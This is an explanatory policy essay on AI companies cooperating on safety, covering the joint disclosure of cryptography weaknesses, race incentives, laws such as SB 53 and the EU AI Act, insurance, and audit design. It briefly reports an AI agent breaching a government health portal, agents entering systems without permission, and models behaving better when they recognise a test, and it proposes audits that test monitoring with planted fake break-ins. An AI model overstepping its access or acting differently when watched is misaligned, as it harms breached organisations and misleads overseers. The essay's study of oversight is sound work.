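OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated more quickly on a problem that also worried the government. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind the encryption that protects the internet, and both companies reported them to the US government. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. It relies on different mathematics and does not share the weaknesses.

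*The New York Times* reported that the NSA had also asked the companies to pause their research on cryptography and limit further work to a small team. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled the markets, and the companies and the government coordinated their public response.

On 5 December the companies issued a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and that they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that they had restricted access to the research. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always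 existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they would not publish their methods.

The companies also promised to move their own systems to the newer encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Outsiders can check part of this promise, because anyone who connects to a company's website can see what kind of encryption the connection uses. They cannot check the company's internal systems in the same way.

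By the time of the statement, the companies had reported the weaknesses and limited access to their findings. Nobody can yet say whether this prevented an attack. The warning gives banks, hospitals and other organisations time to replace their encryption, but how much safer they become depends on how quickly they do it and whether anyone else finds the weaknesses first. The statement acknowledges that American companies are not the only ones doing such research.

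Government pressure is only one possible reason the companies agreed so readily. Neither had much to gain from publishing a way to break encryption, and both depend on the same internet as their customers. Keeping the methods secret was also a much smaller sacrifice than pausing their best models would be. The case is therefore good evidence that rivals can coordinate within weeks when the government is involved and their interests align, but weak evidence that they would do so if one of them had to give up a lead.

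## Whether the lessons carry over to AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic gave up little by keeping their encryption findings secret. Advocates of cooperation think AI companies can manage harder cases too, because firms in other dangerous industries have managed them. Simpson and colleagues argue that joint bodies were key to making flying and nuclear power safer. They draw four lessons from each industry. Five of their seven recommendations are for AI's own joint bodies, and two are for national regulators. They think AI developers have expertise and money that a voluntary programme can use without burdening the companies too heavily.

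Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), researchers at OpenAI, make a more theoretical case in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They argue that companies in a race may each spend less on safety than they would like, because they fear losing to a rival that spends even less. They use "cooperation" to mean that each company keeps taking adequate precautions while still competing on everything else.

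*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) names five conditions that make it easier for AI companies to cooperate on safety. It helps if companies trust one another, gain a lot when everyone is careful, lose little if a rival cheats, gain little by cheating themselves, and would all be hurt by carelessness. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) illustrates some of these. Companies have little to gain by departing from the USB standard, because their plugs won't fit. The Three Mile Island accident is the example of a loss shared by a whole industry.

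Sceptics reply that airlines and nuclear operators had advantages that AI companies lack, including a regulator that could stop them operating. They also doubt that AI companies can learn from disasters as other industries did. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford gives the example of a Pennsylvania dam that collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people, after which the state passed its first dam safety law. The worst AI disaster might kill everyone, leaving no chance to pass a law afterwards. Voluntary promises could also do harm if they persuade legislators that the companies have the danger under control.

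The table compares AI with the industries that had each advantage.

| Condition | Who had it | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few firms | American nuclear operators | Largely met among the leading American developers |
| Shared reputation | Nuclear operators, chemical companies after Bhopal | Partly met |
| Agreed measures of safety | Airlines, and nuclear operators for ordinary faults | Not met |
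| An insurer or customer who can penalise | Nuclear operators, chemical distributors, garment factories | Barely met |
| Legal backing | Nuclear operators, airlines | Partly met in California and the EU |
| No important outsiders | American nuclear operators, large US airlines | Not met |
| Little commercial gain from being less safe | Airlines, nuclear utilities with regulated prices | Not met |

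Of the conditions that help rival firms cooperate, the one AI meets best is having few firms. Only six companies signed the White House Accord, so each can watch the others closely and would notice if one dropped out.

AI companies share a reputation only in part. After an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare portal, the government proposed new duties for every frontier developer that wants to operate in the country, including those not involved in the breach. But subscribers can easily tell ChatGPT from Claude. If they leave one company for another after an accident, the rival gains and has less reason to help prevent the next one.

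### A race for the same customers

A nuclear utility in Pennsylvania could help one in Georgia without losing business because they served different customers. AI companies sell to the same people, so a company that helps a rival can lose business.

Suppose two companies each earn 100 a year. Testing a new model for another month costs a company 5 and saves it an expected 10 in losses from its own accidents. It also saves the rival an expected 10, because an accident hurts both. If customers never switched, each company would test out of self-interest. But suppose a company that skips the tests releases its model first and takes 30 of its rival's revenue.

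| One company's yearly result | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| It tests | 95 | 55 |
| It skips | 120 | 80 |

A company now earns 25 more by skipping, whatever its rival does, although each would earn 95 if neither skipped and only 80 if both did. To deter a company from skipping, the expected penalty would have to exceed a quarter of its revenue, so embarrassment at an annual dinner is unlikely to be enough.

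Much depends on how much a company gains by being first. Askell and colleagues concede that this may be less than people assume, because a later entrant can copy the leader's research and avoid its mistakes. A company with a comfortable lead also has less reason to cut corners than one that is level with a rival. If the race has no end point, companies will meet again and can retaliate against one that cheats. The threat of retaliation is weaker when progress is very fast, because a company that gets far enough ahead need not fear it.

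Drug companies also race one another to market, but they still run clinical trials. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for their makers. The example shows that competition does not rule out safety, but it is a better argument for legal backing than for a voluntary agreement.

### Developers outside the agreements

No Chinese developer signed the White House Accord or belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. Chinese companies could be included, since Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but an American joint body would have little power over a Chinese member that broke its promises.

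Open-weight models pose a different problem, because anyone can remove their safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI, because an accident could cost more than ordinary compensation can cover. It answers critics of nuclear analogies by pointing out that they mostly have weapons in mind, which are centrally controlled and physically limited. But power stations have physical limits too, so the comparison is weaker for models that anyone can download.

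How much companies outside an agreement matter depends on the danger. If six companies monitor their agents better, those agents will break into fewer hospital databases, whatever a seventh company does. Outsiders matter more for deliberate misuse, because someone who wants help making a virus needs only one capable model without safeguards. If five models refuse, the refusals achieve almost nothing when an equally good sixth complies, but they give governments six months to prepare if the sixth is six months behind. Outsiders weaken an agreement to slow down most of all, because they can use the time to catch up.

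Laws can bind some companies that agreements cannot. OpenAI's 2019 article cites a European directive that made electronics manufacturers stop using lead solder. These manufacturers had little to fear from competitors that kept using lead, because those competitors could not sell in the EU. Rules for entering a market could protect careful AI companies in the same way, at least when they compete for large business customers. Such rules would do less to prevent misuse, because model weights are easier to move across borders than electronics.

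### A risk nobody can count

Suppose an agreement halves the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe, from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would then be about 95%, compared with about 90% if the agreement had no effect, so researchers would learn very little from a decade without one. They would need about 300 years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident, from the record alone, that the yearly risk was below 1%.

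Airlines and nuclear operators partly avoided this problem by counting lesser events, such as close passes between aircraft and emergency reactor shutdowns. Engineers understood how those events could lead to a crash or a meltdown. AI companies can count how often their agents enter systems without permission, but nobody knows how closely that number follows the risk of a catastrophe, since a model that had never done this could still help someone design a pathogen.

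*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that experts disagree more about what to measure in AI than about the goal of a clinical trial or the standard for a safe aircraft. Models also change so fast that auditors checking one before release are assessing a system that is still changing. Askell and colleagues warn that even the developer may be wrong about its own model, because nobody can try every possible input.

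Safety work can still be useful at AI companies, but peer pressure is weaker there than in the nuclear industry because safety results are easier to dispute. A nuclear executive could see that another company's reactors had fewer shutdowns, but an AI executive whose model does badly on a rival's test can argue, perhaps correctly, that the test measures the wrong thing.

### Which laws could back a joint body

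California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which makes a company's own promises enforceable in court. In the Carnegie Endowment's guide to the law, Ziosi and co-authors write that the law is meant to produce evidence for later policies and has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

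SB 53 would strengthen a joint body, because it leaves companies to decide what good practice is. If members wrote the body's standards into their frameworks, breaking those standards could become illegal. But the $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for the companies covered, which all have revenue above $500 million. Companies might also respond by making vaguer promises.

The EU's AI Act has stronger penalties. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. The European Commission can restrict a model, or fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. The Act replaces part of what a joint body might do, though the companies could still develop better tests together.

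Australia's plan is less advanced. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that companies would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluations, report incidents quickly, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with new standards. A regulator could impose significant penalties, but the government has not said how large they would be or when it will introduce a bill. Under such a law, a joint body could help write the standards and train the evaluators, but it would no longer decide whether its members had to accept them.

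Three bills in the US Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them and notes that none would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act would leave the most room for a joint body. It grew out of a draft that, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, would have had federally licensed private organisations audit the largest developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that many of the draft's duties closely followed state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the bill in July to set uniform national rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori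 Trahan's revised version still relies on independent auditors and sets no binding federal safety standards. Somebody would have to decide what the auditors check, and a joint body would be an obvious candidate. That role would give it real influence, but it would also let the companies help decide what they are audited on.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Here too, independent organisations would check the models. The arrangement resembles aviation, where the regulator decides who may fly. A joint body could still spread lessons among its members, but they would care more about the regulator's verdict than the joint body's.

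The SAFE AI Act comes closest to replacing a joint body. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed others. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But American nuclear plants have both government inspectors and a joint body.

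The bill could also make a slowdown possible. Regulators could require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow, so rivals would not need an agreement that might break antitrust law. But most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in June 2027, companies would have until December 2028 to comply with them, although the government could issue emergency orders to stop a model almost at once.

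Campaigners want the government to take the lead. In September more than a dozen groups asked Senate leaders for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law and found that the blueprint's main requirements, including audits and tests for severe risks, depend on methods that do not exist yet. A law could therefore force companies to accept audits before there are good tests to use in them.

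A joint body would still have useful work to do under a strict law. RAND, a research organisation, lists possible models for AI security, including an industry consortium that certifies companies and standards that the government enforces itself. Wildeford points out that voluntary practices often become law once companies have shown that they work, as happened in aviation. Courts can also use common industry practice to decide whether a company was negligent, which gives companies a reason to follow a good standard but also to agree on an easy one.

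### What insurers and customers demand

Insurers have mostly backed away from covering AI. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy changes to create a working market. Some insurers want the business, though. *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (Insurance Journal, 2026) describes a new policy for small American companies that use AI agents.

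An exclusion doesn't reward careful developers, because the customer loses cover whichever model it uses. A policy like Cowbell's could reward them if the premium depended on whose agents the customer chose. Businesses would then save money by buying from a developer that had passed an outside audit.

Insuring the developers themselves is harder. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company warned investors a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover. A company cannot lose more than it has. If one worth 100 risks causing a disaster that costs 1,000, it has a financial reason to treat the disaster as if it cost only 100.

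*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that frontier companies jointly own an insurer, as the nuclear operators do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes making catastrophe cover compulsory and having developers lend the insurer their engineers. It predicts that premiums would be high but affordable for the leading companies. With few clients and a great deal to lose, such an insurer would have to study how a catastrophe might happen instead of waiting for claims. It could also refuse to cover a company that left the joint body, a penalty that the planned Standards Authority lacks.

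Six companies may be too few to pay for a disaster that bankrupts one of them, and as the insurer's owners they might prefer low premiums to premiums that reflect the risk. Catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens, could bring in more capital. Another solution comes from nuclear law, which makes operators responsible for accidents, often requires them to insure, and limits what they owe, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). The limit makes the risk insurable, but it leaves the public to bear losses above it and gives companies less reason to worry about the largest disasters.

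Large customers could act sooner than insurers. Anthropic's filing discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without a fixed limit. These give the company a reason to avoid causing such losses, but they don't set safety conditions. Chemical manufacturers insisted on outside audits of their distributors, but there is little public sign that big corporate buyers insist on them for AI companies. The US government could set an example by making safety checks a condition of selling to it, as OpenAI's blueprint proposes, but it would first need tests that it trusts.

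### An outside audit, weak and strong

Signatories to the White House Accord commit to hiring outside auditors but settle most of the details themselves. An audit could, for example, check only whether a company can stop its agents from entering other organisations' systems and detect it when they do.

| Choice | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | The company, which also pays | An independent body, which pays from a fund that all members support |
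| What does the auditor measure? | Whether the company has written procedures | How often agents get past the controls, and how quickly the company notices |
| Who sees the result? | The company's managers and board | The board and a regulator at once, and the public after time for repairs |
| What does failure cost? | The company writes a plan | The company must repair the fault by a deadline, or a regulator can stop the release |

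An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, shows why it matters who chooses the auditor. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers made all three changes together, the experiment does not show that assigning the auditors would have been enough. But AI evaluators also worry about losing access to a company that they criticise, and a company would find it harder to drop an auditor it did not choose.

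Auditing a company's procedures is the easier option, but it did little for the chemical companies, and offshore operators often fixed only their paperwork. A stronger audit would give AI agents thousands of tasks that give them a reason to get around a block. If none of 3,000 attempts ended in a break-in, the auditor could be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. A company whose agents carry out a million similar tasks a day could still have up to 1,000 break-ins daily.

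The auditor should therefore test the company's monitoring as well. It could secretly add records of 100 fake break-ins to the company's activity logs and count how many the staff or their software flagged within a day. This test would work even if a model behaves better when it recognizes a test. It might also have exposed the kind of delay that kept the Philadelphia police from hearing about a false tip for two months.

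Companies can keep the logs confidential, because customers need only a few comparable figures, such as the share of planted break-ins each company caught. Experience in American workplaces and mines suggests that publishing these figures would make companies try harder, provided someone outside the companies does the counting.

Detection and penalties work best together. Suppose repairing a weak control would cost a company $20 million, mostly because the work would delay a release. If a weak audit has a one-in-five chance of finding the fault, and failing it costs the company $5 million in embarrassment, the expected penalty is $1 million. If a strong audit has a three-in-five chance and failing it costs $50 million, the expected penalty is $30 million, which is enough to make the repair worthwhile. Improving detection alone would raise the expected penalty to only $3 million, and increasing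 the penalty alone would raise it to $10 million, both less than the cost of the repair.

A false alarm in a strong audit could delay a useful model, so companies would need a quick way to appeal. Giving auditors access to unreleased models would also give thieves another way to steal them. These risks are reasons to limit who handles the models and to start with a few well-understood tests, but they don't justify letting companies choose their own auditors or keep every result private.

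The six signatories could adopt the first three parts of the strong version without waiting for Congress. They cannot easily add the fourth, because rivals that jointly blocked a competitor's model would risk an antitrust case. Until one of the bills passes, the penalty for failing an American audit will depend largely on informal pressure from the White House and on whether customers buy elsewhere.
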